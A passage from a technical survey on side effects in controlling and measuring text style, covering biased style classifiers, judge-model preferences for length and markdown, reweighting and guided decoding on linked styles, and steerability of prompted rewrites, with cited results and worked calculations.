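| Polite, positive | 400 | 40 (10%) | 8 (2%) |
| Polite, negative | 100 | 10 (10%) | 40 (40%) |
| Impolite, positive | 150 | 15 (10%) | 45 (30%) |
| Impolite, negative | 350 | 35 (10%) | 7 (2%) |
| All | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |

Both classifiers are 90 per cent accurate, but B is partly measuring sentiment. It does very well when the two styles agree and badly when they don't. If all four combinations of the two styles count equally, A's accuracy is still 90 per cent, while B's drops to 81.5 per cent.

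An error rate for a rare combination is useful only if it is measured on enough messages. With 100 polite and negative messages, B's error rate of 40 per cent is uncertain by about ten points either way. With only ten messages, four errors would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent. The test set should therefore be balanced, with perhaps 100 messages for each combination, which usually means searching for the rare ones or paying people to write them. Messages for all four combinations should come from the same source. If the polite and negative texts were all rejection letters, a classifier could do well by recognising rejection letters.

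Balancing one attribute carelessly can also replace a shortcut with its opposite. RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing automatic scorers, limits the length of the better answers so that a scorer can't succeed by picking the longer one. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shorter answer is now the better one in 59.7 per cent of pairs.

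Minimal pairs are more precise, because the two texts differ in only one attribute. A politeness score should be higher for "Could you tell me why the update failed?" than for "Tell me why the update failed." Replacing "failed" with "worked" should not change the score. Both checks are necessary, because a classifier that gave every text the same score would pass the second check.

It is hard to make pairs of texts that differ in only one feature, because a language model asked to make a text more formal may also tidy the grammar or add a sentence. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a model to rewrite each text twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. The paper compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that any changes the model tends to make whenever it rewrites would appear in both.

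Even then, people should check a sample. Chen and colleagues asked a model to add filler to scientific claims without changing their meaning. For 67 per cent of the padded versions in the first batch, most annotators thought the new text claimed either more or less than the original, because phrases like "as is well known" assert something. Screening for a fixed list of such phrases reduced this to 11 per cent.

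### Judge models

A judge model is a language model asked to score or compare texts on an attribute. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues found in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026) that 46 per cent of the 2025 text-generation papers they studied used judge models and 43 per cent used human evaluation. Only 16 per cent of that year's papers checked a judge model against human evaluation.

LLM judges don't need a separate training set for each style, so they avoid the narrowest shortcuts, such as treating the word "OpenCV" as a sign of politeness. They can also be very accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models rate the sentiment of 501 sentences on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, a judge's mean rating differed from the human mean by 0.07 points, and its rating of a single sentence differed from the human rating by 0.37.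 That is accurate enough for most purposes. But the test covered one attribute at a time and wasn't designed to include many rare combinations of attributes, so a judge that partly relied on a second attribute could still have done well.

The results are less encouraging when a judge has to weigh several qualities at once. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges to compare chatbots' answers on style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness, and to give an overall preference. Across four judges, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. The researchers conclude that judges put style first, but the correlations could equally arise because judges give high style marks to answers they already like.

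Their second experiment is better evidence because it changed the answers. They had another model rewrite the top-scoring chatbot's answers without altering any facts. Making the answers sarcastic lowered the overall score by 96 per cent, and compressing them lowered it by 63 per cent. Adding one important factual error to each original answer lowered it by only 13 per cent. Compression may well have removed useful detail, so the 63 per cent figure is hard to interpret, but the gap between sarcasm and error is too large to dismiss. An overall quality score is a poor way to check whether a change of tone left the content intact.

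#### Formatting and length

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured judges' preferences using pairs of answers with the same content, which a fair judge would call a tie. One set compared plain prose with markdown (headings, bullets and bold type). Another compared an answer with a padded version nearly three times as long. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the markdown or longer version, minus the share in which it chose the other. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including the same five models, and the last column shows each model's correlation between the difference in length and the verdict.

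| Judge | Preference for markdown (Soumik) | Preference for longer version (Soumik) | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.0031 |

Norman and colleagues conclude that length bias is now small, but three of these five judges clearly favoured the longer version in Soumik's pairs. The most likely reason for the difference is that the answers in the larger study varied in accuracy and much else besides length. If the longer answers are often worse, for example, a preference for length can fail to show up in the correlation. Soumik's controlled pairs are the better guide for comparing a text with its restyled version, because the content should be the same there too.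 These five models are no longer new, so a current judge needs its own test.

Whether a preference counts as a bias depends on what people prefer. On 30 of Soumik's pairs, two people chose markdown 57 per cent of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. But in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people liked lists almost as much as the models did. The difference was clearer for flattery in that study, where three judge models chose the more flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

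Bharadwaj and colleagues also traced such preferences to training data. They studied reward models, which are trained on people's choices between two answers to predict which one people would prefer. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, people had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than chance. Yet on pairs that differed mainly in jargon, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. Retraining the models on examples where the answer with the unwanted feature loses cut the average rate of disagreement across five features from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent.

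#### Missed changes and general impressions

Judges can also miss a change they should score. Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. The judges kept their verdict 94.5 per cent of the time when an edit left the claim's strength and scope alone, but changed it only 31.9 per cent of the time when an edit made the claim go too far. When the edit removed a hedge such as "may", they changed it only 21 per cent of the time. Hedging is a standard way to be polite, so a politeness judge could also miss the removal of a hedge, although nobody has tested that here.

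The halo effect is also a risk when looking for side effects, because a judge that scores both politeness and sentiment in a single response may give them related scores even when they are unrelated in the text. Each attribute should again have its own request, which is the default in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026).

### Checking a judge against people or another judge

The best check is to have people label a sample of the texts the judge will score, because results from other texts may not carry over. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a politeness judge matched human labels on 91 per cent of 43 messages written for the study, but on only 70 per cent of 135 pieces of feedback from another dataset. It recognised all 31 blunt remarks but only one of 14 veiled criticisms. The annotators of the second dataset knew what the speaker privately thought, so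 they could label "It was interesting" as a criticism, but the judge did not have that information.

Raw agreement with people can overstate a judge's reliability. Norman and colleagues report that 85 per cent agreement on one popular benchmark corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Repeating the same request is also a weak check, because two of their judges gave nearly identical verdicts every time and still favoured answers according to whether they came first or second.

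A good result on one dataset may also be luck. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports that the wordier of two answers is the preferred one about 79 per cent of the time in one dataset and 27 per cent in another. A judge that favours long answers would therefore appear very accurate if tested only on the first.

When human labels are scarce, a second judge is a reasonable partial check. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) repeated part of its analysis with a different company's model, and the two judges agreed on the direction of all five effects on linguistic style. But judges can share a bias. Four of Soumik's five judges, from three companies, had the same bias about markdown.

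*APM* (2026) describes a test that needs no labels. The judge scores each text once for following a style and once for avoiding it, and the two scores should mirror each other. This catches a judge that gives high scores to everything, but not one that scores warmth as politeness, because its two scores could still mirror each other.

The judge and the rating scale should also stay the same throughout a comparison. Sunkavalli found that moving to a newer version of one model lowered essay scores by 133 points out of 1,000, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that changing only the rating scale could shift a judge's average error by up to 0.93 points on their seven-point scale. If different versions scored the original and restyled texts, the shift would look like a side effect of the restyling. Scoring the same 20 essays under both versions was usually enough to detect four of Sunkavalli's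 five version changes.

### How a faulty measure invents and hides side effects

Checking a system with classifier B can show a large side effect on politeness that never happened. Suppose the system rewrites 500 negative messages, half of them polite, to make them positive without changing their politeness. B labels 31 per cent of the originals as polite, because it misses many messages that are both polite and negative, but it labels 64 per cent of the new versions as polite. If the system's task had been to make the messages more polite, the same figures would look like success, even though it had only added cheerful words.

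Now suppose the system makes every message both positive and impolite. True politeness falls from 50 per cent to zero, but B labels 30 per cent of impolite, positive messages as polite, so its figure only falls from 31 per cent to 30 and the loss would go unnoticed.

Known error rates can be corrected for. Among positive messages, B labels 98 per cent of the polite ones and 30 per cent of the impolite ones as polite, so the true polite share is (B's figure − 0.30) / 0.68. This formula converts a figure of 64 per cent to 50 per cent and a figure of 30 per cent to zero, which are the true shares. The correction works only if B makes errors at the same rates on the rewritten messages as on the test set, which can be checked by labelling a sample of the rewritten messages by hand.

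## Training or guiding a text generator on linked styles

One way to control a style is to train a text generator on examples that each begin with a label, such as "polite" or "impolite". The user then supplies a label and the generator writes to match it, but it also reproduces whatever else was common in the examples with that label. Guided decoding can have the same side effect. Researchers did much of their work on both methods between 2021 and 2024, with small models such as GPT-2, so most of the scores in this section are out of date. The arithmetic behind them still applies to any model that learns from text in which styles are linked.

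### How a link passes from data to output

Let x be a text, a the target attribute, and z another property linked to a. Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, write what an ordinary generator learns as a sum over the possible values of z:

p(x | a) = Σ_z p(x | a, z) p(z | a)

The side effect comes from the last term. In the invented forum messages, where a is politeness and z is sentiment, 80 per cent of the polite messages are positive. A generator that has learned these messages perfectly will therefore write positive text 80 per cent of the time when asked for politeness, and 30 per cent of the time when asked for impoliteness. A larger model, or more messages from the same forum, would only reproduce these percentages more exactly.

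To break the link, the generator has to set politeness without regard to sentiment. Causal inference calls this an intervention and writes it as do(a). It replaces p(z | a), the share of each sentiment among polite messages, with p(z), its share among all messages:

p(x | do(a)) = Σ_z p(x | a, z) p(z)

Since 55 per cent of all the messages are positive, polite and impolite output are now each 55 per cent positive. The system first picks a sentiment at random, with a 55 per cent chance of positive, then writes a text with that sentiment and the requested politeness.

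The result depends on the choice of z. Statisticians use the formula to adjust for confounders, and sentiment is a doubtful confounder because thanking someone makes a message both polite and positive. The board a message comes from is a better choice. On the gardening board, 90 per cent of polite messages are positive, compared with 40 per cent on the politics board, and each board supplies half of all messages. Adjusting only for the board therefore makes 65 per cent of polite output positive, and 49 per cent of impolite output. This removes the part of the link between politeness and sentiment that comes from topic and keeps the part that may come from thanks and praise, which is probably what a company writing to its customers wants. Someone who writes rejection letters doesn't need either average and should ask for polite, negative text directly.

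### Reweighting the examples

The easiest way to approximate an intervention is to weight each training example by p(z) / p(z | a). The weight is 0.55 / 0.80, or 0.69, for polite and positive messages, and 0.45 / 0.20, or 2.25, for polite and negative ones. The 400 positive messages then count as 275 and the 100 negative ones as 225, so 55 per cent of the weighted total is positive. Statisticians usually write the same weight as p(a) / p(a | z) and call the method inverse propensity weighting.

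The cost is that a few messages now have a large influence, so their chance peculiarities matter more. A standard formula estimates how many equally weighted examples would be as informative:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 500² / (400 × 0.69² + 100 × 2.25²) ≈ 360

The 500 polite messages are therefore worth about 360, which is still better than the 222 that would remain if positive messages were discarded until the proportions were right. The loss grows steeply as the link gets stronger. If only 10 of the 500 polite messages were negative, each would need a weight of 22.5, and the 500 would be worth about 48. Weighting could not help if none were negative.

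Hu and Li only suggested reweighting as future work, but *FAST* (Chai, Pryzant and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar method. They trained BART, a small text-to-text model, to write short or long headlines for news articles according to a label. Some kinds of article usually have long headlines, and the model had learned this. It produced the requested length 89.6 per cent of the time when that matched the length of the article's real headline, and 64.1 per cent of the time when it didn't.

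The researchers then drew a new training set from the old one, sampling each example with probability proportional to its inverse propensity weight. This almost removed the link. A classifier's accuracy at predicting headline length from the article fell from 80 to 52 per cent, where guessing would give 50. But on a balanced test set, the generator's compliance rose only from 78 to 79 per cent, and its headlines resembled human ones slightly less.

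Chai and colleagues blame the repetition of rare examples, which a model may memorise instead of learning from. When they drew 10,000 examples without repeats, compliance rose from 71.9 to 74.2 per cent, with no measurable loss of quality. Wrong labels also cause problems, because a mislabelled example often looks like a rare combination and so gets a large weight.

Their second method worked better. The first model generates the missing examples, such as a short headline for an article that has only a long one. A classifier or rule discards any that lack the requested attribute, and a new model trains on the original examples and the remaining new ones. Compliance rose from 78 to 82.5 per cent for headlines and from 68 to 80.5 per cent for search advertisements, where the label set the kind of appeal. The filter discarded 25 to 40 per cent of the new examples. Without it, compliance on headlines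 fell to about 73 per cent, below that of the ordinary model.

Human ratings of the advertisements were more modest, with compliance rising from 52.1 to 58.4 per cent. The filter also checks only the requested attribute. Anyone using this method to produce polite and negative messages would have to check both politeness and sentiment, or the new examples could reintroduce the link between them.

### Guided decoding

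Guided decoding combines a language model, which gives the probability P(x) of any text, with a classifier, which gives the probability P(s | x) that the text has style s:

P(x | s) ∝ P(x) P(s | x)

The simplest version is to generate many texts and keep those that the classifier accepts. Faster versions adjust the model's choices while it writes.

The link between the styles can enter through either factor in the formula. By Bayes' rule, the formula again gives the ordinary conditional distribution, but now based on the language model's distribution of texts. If the model produces the same mix of styles as the forum, 80 per cent of the texts that a perfect politeness classifier accepts will be positive.

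The classifier can also create a link between styles that the language model doesn't have. Suppose a model writes 250 texts of each combination of politeness and sentiment, and classifier B from the previous section selects the polite ones. B accepts 98 per cent of the polite and positive texts, 60 per cent of the polite and negative ones, 30 per cent of the impolite and positive ones, and 2 per cent of the impolite and negative ones. Of the 475 texts it accepts, 80 are impolite and 67 per cent are positive, compared with 50 per cent positive for a perfect classifier. If the model writes like the forum, its own link adds to the classifier's, and 87 per cent of the accepted texts are positive.

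For two styles, the formula gains another factor:

P(x | s₁, s₂) ∝ P(x) P(s₁ | x) P(s₂ | x)

*TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) uses this rule and states that it assumes the two styles are independent once the text is fixed. The assumption is harmless when both classifiers are accurate, because the text then determines both labels. When they aren't, the classifiers can conflict on a request for polite and negative text, because a politeness classifier that relies on warm words will penalise the words that make the text negative.

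Kang and Hovy used this formula in their GPT-2 experiment. For single styles, they took 20 openings, such as "Meaning of life is", and generated ten continuations of each opening for every label. The table compares the human ratings, out of 5, for pairs of styles with those for single styles.

| | Polite | Impolite | No politeness requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3.11 | 2.45 | 3.4 |
| Negative | 2.52 | 2.89 | 2.4 |
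| No sentiment requested | 3.6 | 2.8 | |

Whether the styles match explains nearly all the variation among the four pairings. The two matching pairs average 3.00 and the two mixed pairs 2.49, a difference of 0.51. Polite text averages only 0.15 more than impolite text, and positive text only 0.08 more than negative text.

Guided decoding would probably produce this pattern even if people found every pairing equally natural, because GPT-2 presumably assigns a low probability, P(x), to text that is both polite and negative, and each classifier may rely on cues from the other style. The study gives only one score for each pairing, so it isn't clear whether the polite and negative texts fell short on politeness or on negativity. In a separate test, the generated text matched its intended style better as the classifiers' training progressed, so the classifiers were at least partly responsible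 for the shortfall.

### Coupled reviews and biographies

Hu and Li tried to learn the interventional distribution when most examples have no label for z, as is common. Their first dataset contains 510,000 Yelp reviews, chosen so that 90 per cent of the restaurant reviews are positive and 90 per cent of the others, such as reviews of shops, are negative. Sentiment is the target attribute and category is the confounder. Only 10,000 reviews have a category label, and about 1,000 of those reverse the usual pairing of sentiment and category.

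The second dataset contains 43,000 online biographies, with gender as the target attribute and occupation as the confounder. The researchers sorted occupations into two groups, one including nurses, dietitians and paralegals and the other including rappers, DJs and surgeons. They chose the biographies so that gender and occupation group match in 95 per cent of them. Only 3,000 have an occupation label, and 150 of those go against the pattern.

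Their system has two main parts, both built on GPT-2. One compresses each text into a vector z, which stands for the confounding factors, and the other writes a text from z and the attribute a. To generate a review, the system draws z from the whole range of training texts, regardless of the sentiment the user requests, and then writes the review from z and that sentiment.

This alone doesn't guarantee that z and a stay separate, so the training adds three objectives. First, when the system rewrites a text with the opposite attribute, an attribute classifier must recognise the change. Second, the rewritten text must have the same z as the original. Third, where the category or occupation is known, the rewritten text's z must still predict it.

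In the table, "match" is how often, in percent, a classifier's guess about category or occupation is the one usually linked to the requested attribute, so 50 means no link. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and lower values usually indicate more fluent text.

| Data | System | Correct attribute (%) | Match (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Ordinary generator | 79.1 | 78.7 | 50.4 |
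| Reviews | Ordinary, with category labels | 80.3 | 78.9 | 50.8 |
| Reviews | Causal, first objective only | 91.1 | 89.2 | 54.1 |
| Reviews | Causal, all three objectives | 96.3 | 59.8 | 51.3 |
| Biographies | Ordinary generator | 95.5 | 84.7 | 17.0 |
| Biographies | Ordinary, with occupation labels | 93.3 | 72.3 | 18.5 |
| Biographies | Causal, first objective only | 97.3 | 70.1 | 29.4 |
| Biographies | Causal, all three objectives | 99.2 | 62.4 | 32.0 |

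The full system removes most of the link in both datasets and also improves control. For the biographies, the fairer comparison is with the ordinary generator that also had occupation labels (real for some texts, predicted for the rest), which reduces the gain from 22 points to 10. Human raters checked 100 texts from each of these two systems and found a drop from 73 to 56 for reviews and from 82 to 60 for biographies. With so few texts, 56 is compatible with no link.

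The third row is the most useful result for anyone checking a style control. Training with the first objective alone improved control of sentiment by 12 points, but it also raised the match with category from 78.7 to 89.2. The attribute classifier that supplied the training signal had learned from the coupled reviews, and was only 83 per cent accurate on a balanced test set. It presumably scored positive restaurant reviews as positive more readily than positive shop reviews. Measuring only sentiment would have made this version look like a clear success. The gender classifier was 91 per cent accurate on balanced data, and training with it did not cause the same problem.

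The full system produced less fluent biographies, as measured by perplexity, which nearly doubled. Part of the increase may come from the measure, since even a well-written biography of a female rapper will have high perplexity if the language model was trained on few of them. Human ratings suggest a smaller loss of fluency, from 4.43 for the generator with occupation labels to 4.25 for the full system, on a five-point scale.

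Hu and Li also used the system to reverse the sentiment of existing reviews. An older method showed a slightly weaker link than theirs on this task, with a match of 60.2 against 61.4. But it reversed the sentiment in only 35 per cent of cases, against 77 per cent for theirs, and often returned the text unaltered. A figure for side effects therefore means little without the success rate, because a method that leaves the text unchanged has no side effects.

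### Balancing the training set

If rare combinations are the problem, the obvious remedy is to include equal numbers of every combination. Das, Ma and Kang (2023) tested this in *Balancing Effect of Training Dataset Distribution of Multiple Styles*, using T5, another small text-to-text model, and two styles, formality and arousal (how excited a text sounds). They paraphrased sentences to remove their style, labeled the originals with classifiers, and trained the model to turn each paraphrase back into its original. They did this with two training sets of the same size.

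| Combination | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, aroused | 3,395 | 8,685 |
| Formal, unaroused | 3,395 | 2,792 |
| Informal, aroused | 3,395 | 1,275 |
| Informal, unaroused | 3,395 | 828 |

The model trained on the balanced set matched the requested styles more often than the model trained on the skewed set, and this held when the researchers added a third and a fourth style. In one example, the researchers asked both models to make "Yeah, I don't understand all the hate" less formal and less excited. The model trained on the skewed set changed "don't" to "do not", which is more formal, while the other wrote "I'm not gonna understand the hate".

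The experiment provides less evidence about linked styles than it appears to, because the phi coefficient for the skewed set is only about 0.12. Text that is both informal and unaroused is rare there because informal text is rare and unaroused text is fairly rare. If the two styles were unrelated, the set would have about 560 such examples, fewer than the actual 828. The skewed set therefore mainly tests what happens when 85 per cent of the examples are formal. Das and colleagues say they don't claim their method works for "entangled" styles.

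They also relied on automatic scores, with no human evaluation, and some of their examples suggest that balanced training can change the meaning. Given a sentence asking whether it wouldn't be great if Donald Trump ran for a third party, the model trained on the balanced set began "It wouldn't be nice if Trump went to the third party", which reverses the opinion. The model trained on the skewed set kept the opinion. Even with balanced training, the rarest combination of three styles in the test output had a perplexity of about 600, compared with 115 for the most common one. Balancing helped the rarest combination only a little, since its perplexity was about 650 with skewed training.

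### Inventing the missing combinations

Balancing data by discarding examples wastes data and fails when a combination of styles rarely occurs. *Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MAGIC, a system that creates the missing examples as vectors instead of text. MAGIC controls the topic, sentiment and toxicity of text from GPT-2.

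One small network extracts a topic vector from each news sentence, another extracts a sentiment vector, and the sum of the two represents the sentence. To make up for a shortage of cheerful business news, the system adds the topic vector of a gloomy business sentence to the sentiment vector of a cheerful sentence. The result is a counterfactual vector, which represents a cheerful business sentence that nobody has written. Training uses these vectors alongside the real ones, and also draws an example of the opposite sentiment for each news sentence it uses. When a user requests a combination, the system builds more counterfactual vectors and uses them to guide the generator.

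This works only if the sentiment vector contains no information about topic. To encourage that, the generator is trained to reconstruct each sentence from its own topic vector and the sentiment vector of a sentence on another topic. A second penalty is meant to keep sentiment out of the topic vector. The separation is good but incomplete. Texts about world news scored 90.7 for topic with their own sentiment vectors, but only 74.9 with sentiment vectors from business news.

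Liu and colleagues compared MAGIC with eight earlier systems on a balanced training set and on one in which 70 per cent of the news sentences were negative. The table gives the average score for topic, sentiment and absence of toxicity for some of these systems. PPLM, which Kang and Hovy adapted, and GeDi both use guided decoding.

| System | Balanced | 70% negative | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 71.0 | 70.7 | −0.3 |
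| GeDi | 81.4 | 82.3 | +0.9 |
| MacLaSa | 88.2 | 84.7 | −3.5 |
| PriorControl | 92.2 | 86.2 | −6.0 |
| MAGIC | 92.9 | 92.6 | −0.3 |

MAGIC's score barely fell with the imbalanced data, while PriorControl, its closest rival, lost six points. The guided systems' scores also held steady, but PPLM in particular scored much lower to begin with. MAGIC's text was less predictable than PriorControl's, with a perplexity of 43 against 34 on the imbalanced data and 55 against 30 on the balanced data. The researchers suggest that separating the vectors for different attributes may disturb the space the generator works from.

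This test has the same weakness as the one by Das and colleagues. In every topic, 70 per cent of the sentences were negative, so knowing the topic of a news sentence doesn't help to predict its sentiment. The results show that MAGIC works well when positive examples are scarce, but the test didn't cover the harder case in which sentiment varies by topic, for example if business news were 90 per cent negative and sport 90 per cent positive.

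The counterfactual vectors also matter more during generation than during training. Leaving them out of training lowered the average from 92.6 to 90.5, while leaving them out of generation lowered it to 86.9.

### What newer work adds

Newer studies pay more attention to styles that overlap. A common way to combine several styles is to prepare a version of the language model for each and add up their log-probabilities for the next word. If the polite version and the positive version both make "lovely" more likely, the sum counts that increase twice. *Palette of Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite case, in which one version writes formally and another in a child's tone. Because a child's tone is also informal, the combined text is less formal than intended.

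Their remedy is to multiply each version's log-probability by a coefficient that changes from word to word. To test it, they combined an instruction for harmless, slightly negative reviews with one for very positive reviews. The average score for positive sentiment rose from 0.533 to 0.556. The gain may be small partly because their implementation only lets the coefficient vary between about 2.4 and 3. The coefficient also depends on one version's probabilities at a time, so it can't reflect which styles overlap.

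Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *C3TG*, penalise side effects directly. Their system writes a draft by combining versions of Llama 2 in the way just described, scores it with classifiers for up to 17 attributes, and has a language model rewrite it. It tries to minimise

E(x) = Σ αᵢ |Cᵢ(x) − Tᵢ| + Σ βⱼ |Cⱼ(x) − Cⱼ(x_prev)|

The first sum measures how far each target attribute's score C is from the requested value T. The second measures how much every other attribute has changed since the previous version. The weights β depend on how strongly the attributes correlate.

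The researchers also report the average change in all the attributes they did not ask to change, which most of the earlier studies do not report. They requested one pair of conflicting emotions (fear and joy) and one pair of overlapping emotions (romance and love).

| Method | Side effects, conflicting pair | Side effects, overlapping pair |
|---|---|---|
| Adding log-probabilities | 0.38 | 0.31 |
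| Prompting | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| C3TG | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The penalty seems to work, but side effects remain, and the system is 1.6 times slower than the fastest alternative. Because each rewrite is compared with the previous version rather than the first draft, small changes can also accumulate over several rewrites. If the same classifiers guide the rewriting and measure the result, the scores will be too high, because rewriting can raise them through the classifiers' mistakes. Hu and Li's 89.2 per cent figure illustrates why a fair check would use separate classifiers.

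Controlling one attribute doesn't always change another. *TRACE Back from the Future* reports that guiding text to be political left its toxicity largely unchanged, and that guiding it to be non-toxic largely preserved its political content. Both could be controlled together about as well as separately. In contrast, *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026), a study of small add-on modules for language models, found that modules trained to control both sentiment and topic controlled each one less well than modules trained for it alone.

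When researchers use generated text in experiments, side effects can distort their conclusions. Someone might generate polite and blunt versions of a message to test whether politeness makes readers more willing to help. If the polite versions are also warmer, the effect of politeness estimated from a simple comparison will include the effect of warmth. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* that this bias can be large, and they reduce it with a statistical correction after the text has been generated.

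*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained image generators on some combinations of properties and tested them on others. Covering more combinations in training helped more than adding examples of each. If the same holds for text, a team with a fixed budget should first collect a few examples each of many rare style combinations, rather than many examples of a few. Nobody seems to have tested this for politeness and sentiment.

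Reweighting can't help when a combination of styles never occurs in the data, but Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found a way to learn one style without the other in such cases. They fine-tuned a chat model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capitals, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without the instruction, the model answered in English, still often in capitals. The unwanted trait may only be dormant, though. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that some later prompts can bring such traits back, especially prompts that put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training.

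## Asking a language model for a style in the prompt

Most people who want a style from a language model now ask for it in a prompt, such as "make this more formal" or "please be concise". They need no labelled examples or classifier, but they can't control what the model has learned to associate with the word "formal". The model may change formality by the wrong amount, or it may change something else as well. These faults have different remedies, so it helps to measure them separately.

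### The error as a distance

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) treats a text as a point in a space where each axis measures one attribute from 0 (very low) to 1 (very high). The source text, the goal and the model's output are each a point in this space. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the output and the goal.

Suppose a teacher has an informal reading passage and wants a harder version for an older class, with the same informal tone. Reading difficulty is the first coordinate and formality the second. The source is at (0.3, 0.3) and the goal at (0.6, 0.3), which on the scales that Chang and colleagues use means going from about grade 6 to grade 9 in an American school. The model returns a text at (0.5, 0.5). The steering error is

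√((0.6 − 0.5)² + (0.3 − 0.5)²) ≈ 0.22

The error has one part in the requested direction and one perpendicular to it. The output moves 0.2 in the requested direction instead of 0.3, so the miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.3, or 0.33. Formality also rises by 0.2, which was not requested. The output is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.28, away from the source, so the orthogonality is 0.2 / 0.28, or 0.71.

In general, let z₀ be the source, z* the goal, ẑ the output, and u a vector of length 1 pointing from the source to the goal. Then

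miscalibration = |(z* − ẑ)·u| / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = ‖(z* − ẑ) − ((z* − ẑ)·u)u‖ / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual change. In the example, that angle is 45 degrees. Orthogonality therefore measures only direction. A tiny change purely in formality would score 1, the worst possible value. Returning the passage unaltered counts as 0, as does making it easier instead of harder while keeping formality the same. A low orthogonality is a good result only if miscalibration is also low.

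When a request names several attributes, orthogonality measures errors in their relative proportions as well as side effects. Suppose someone asks for a text to become longer by 0.6 and more formal by 0.2, and the model raises both by 0.4. The orthogonality is 0.45, even though nothing unrequested has changed.

### Requests with and against the usual link

Chang and colleagues measured four attributes with fixed formulas. Reading difficulty depends on sentence length and syllables per word. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise the formality score, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it. The other two attributes are variety of vocabulary and number of words. These formulas are crude, but they don't mix up styles the way a trained classifier can.

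The main test used 64 passages from news stories, Reddit posts, novels and summaries of television episodes, with 32 goals for each passage. Every request named three of the four attributes. The researchers spread the goals evenly, so "more formal but shorter" counted as much as "more formal and longer", which is much more common.

The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion one, but they were hardly better at changing the text in the requested direction. Llama 3.3 had the best median orthogonality, 0.718, which means its changes were typically about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. A change in a random direction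 in four dimensions would typically score about 0.91, so the models were following the requests, but loosely. Some of the 0.718 must come from wrong proportions among the three requested attributes, but the study doesn't report how much.

The evidence for a coupling is clearer for reading difficulty and formality. When a request mentioned difficulty but not formality, harder texts still came out more formal. On Llama 3.3, the median error was 0.404 for requests that went with this link, such as "harder to read and more formal", and 0.535 for requests that went against it, such as "harder to read and less formal". The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the study showed the same pattern. Schoch and colleagues had found the same link in formal rewrites by people.

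### Better wording, more attempts, more training

Rewording the request improved the amount of change more than its direction. On Llama 3.1 8B, Chang and colleagues tried adding specific advice ("Reduce the use of contractions"), asking the model to list its edits first, and forbidding any other change "even if it makes the rewritten text sound unnatural". The specific advice, without the prohibition, cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. The prohibition reduced orthogonality a little, but the model also made less of the requested change. A user who adds "don't change anything else" should therefore expect a smaller change overall, which may be the only reason the rewrite seems to have fewer side effects.

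Another option is to generate several answers and keep the one closest to the goal. With four attempts, the small Llama model reached a median error of 0.404, lower than any model in the study reached with one attempt. Each further doubling of the number of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031, so even 128 attempts can't have brought it below about 0.25. The experimenters used the exact coordinates of each goal to pick the closest answer, so someone who types "slightly more formal" would have to turn that into a number before using this method.

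The model could therefore give good answers but rarely did, which suggests training it to give them more often. Chang and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They used only reading difficulty and formality, and each request named one. The table gives averages for 1,024 requests about passages the model had not seen in training.

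| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

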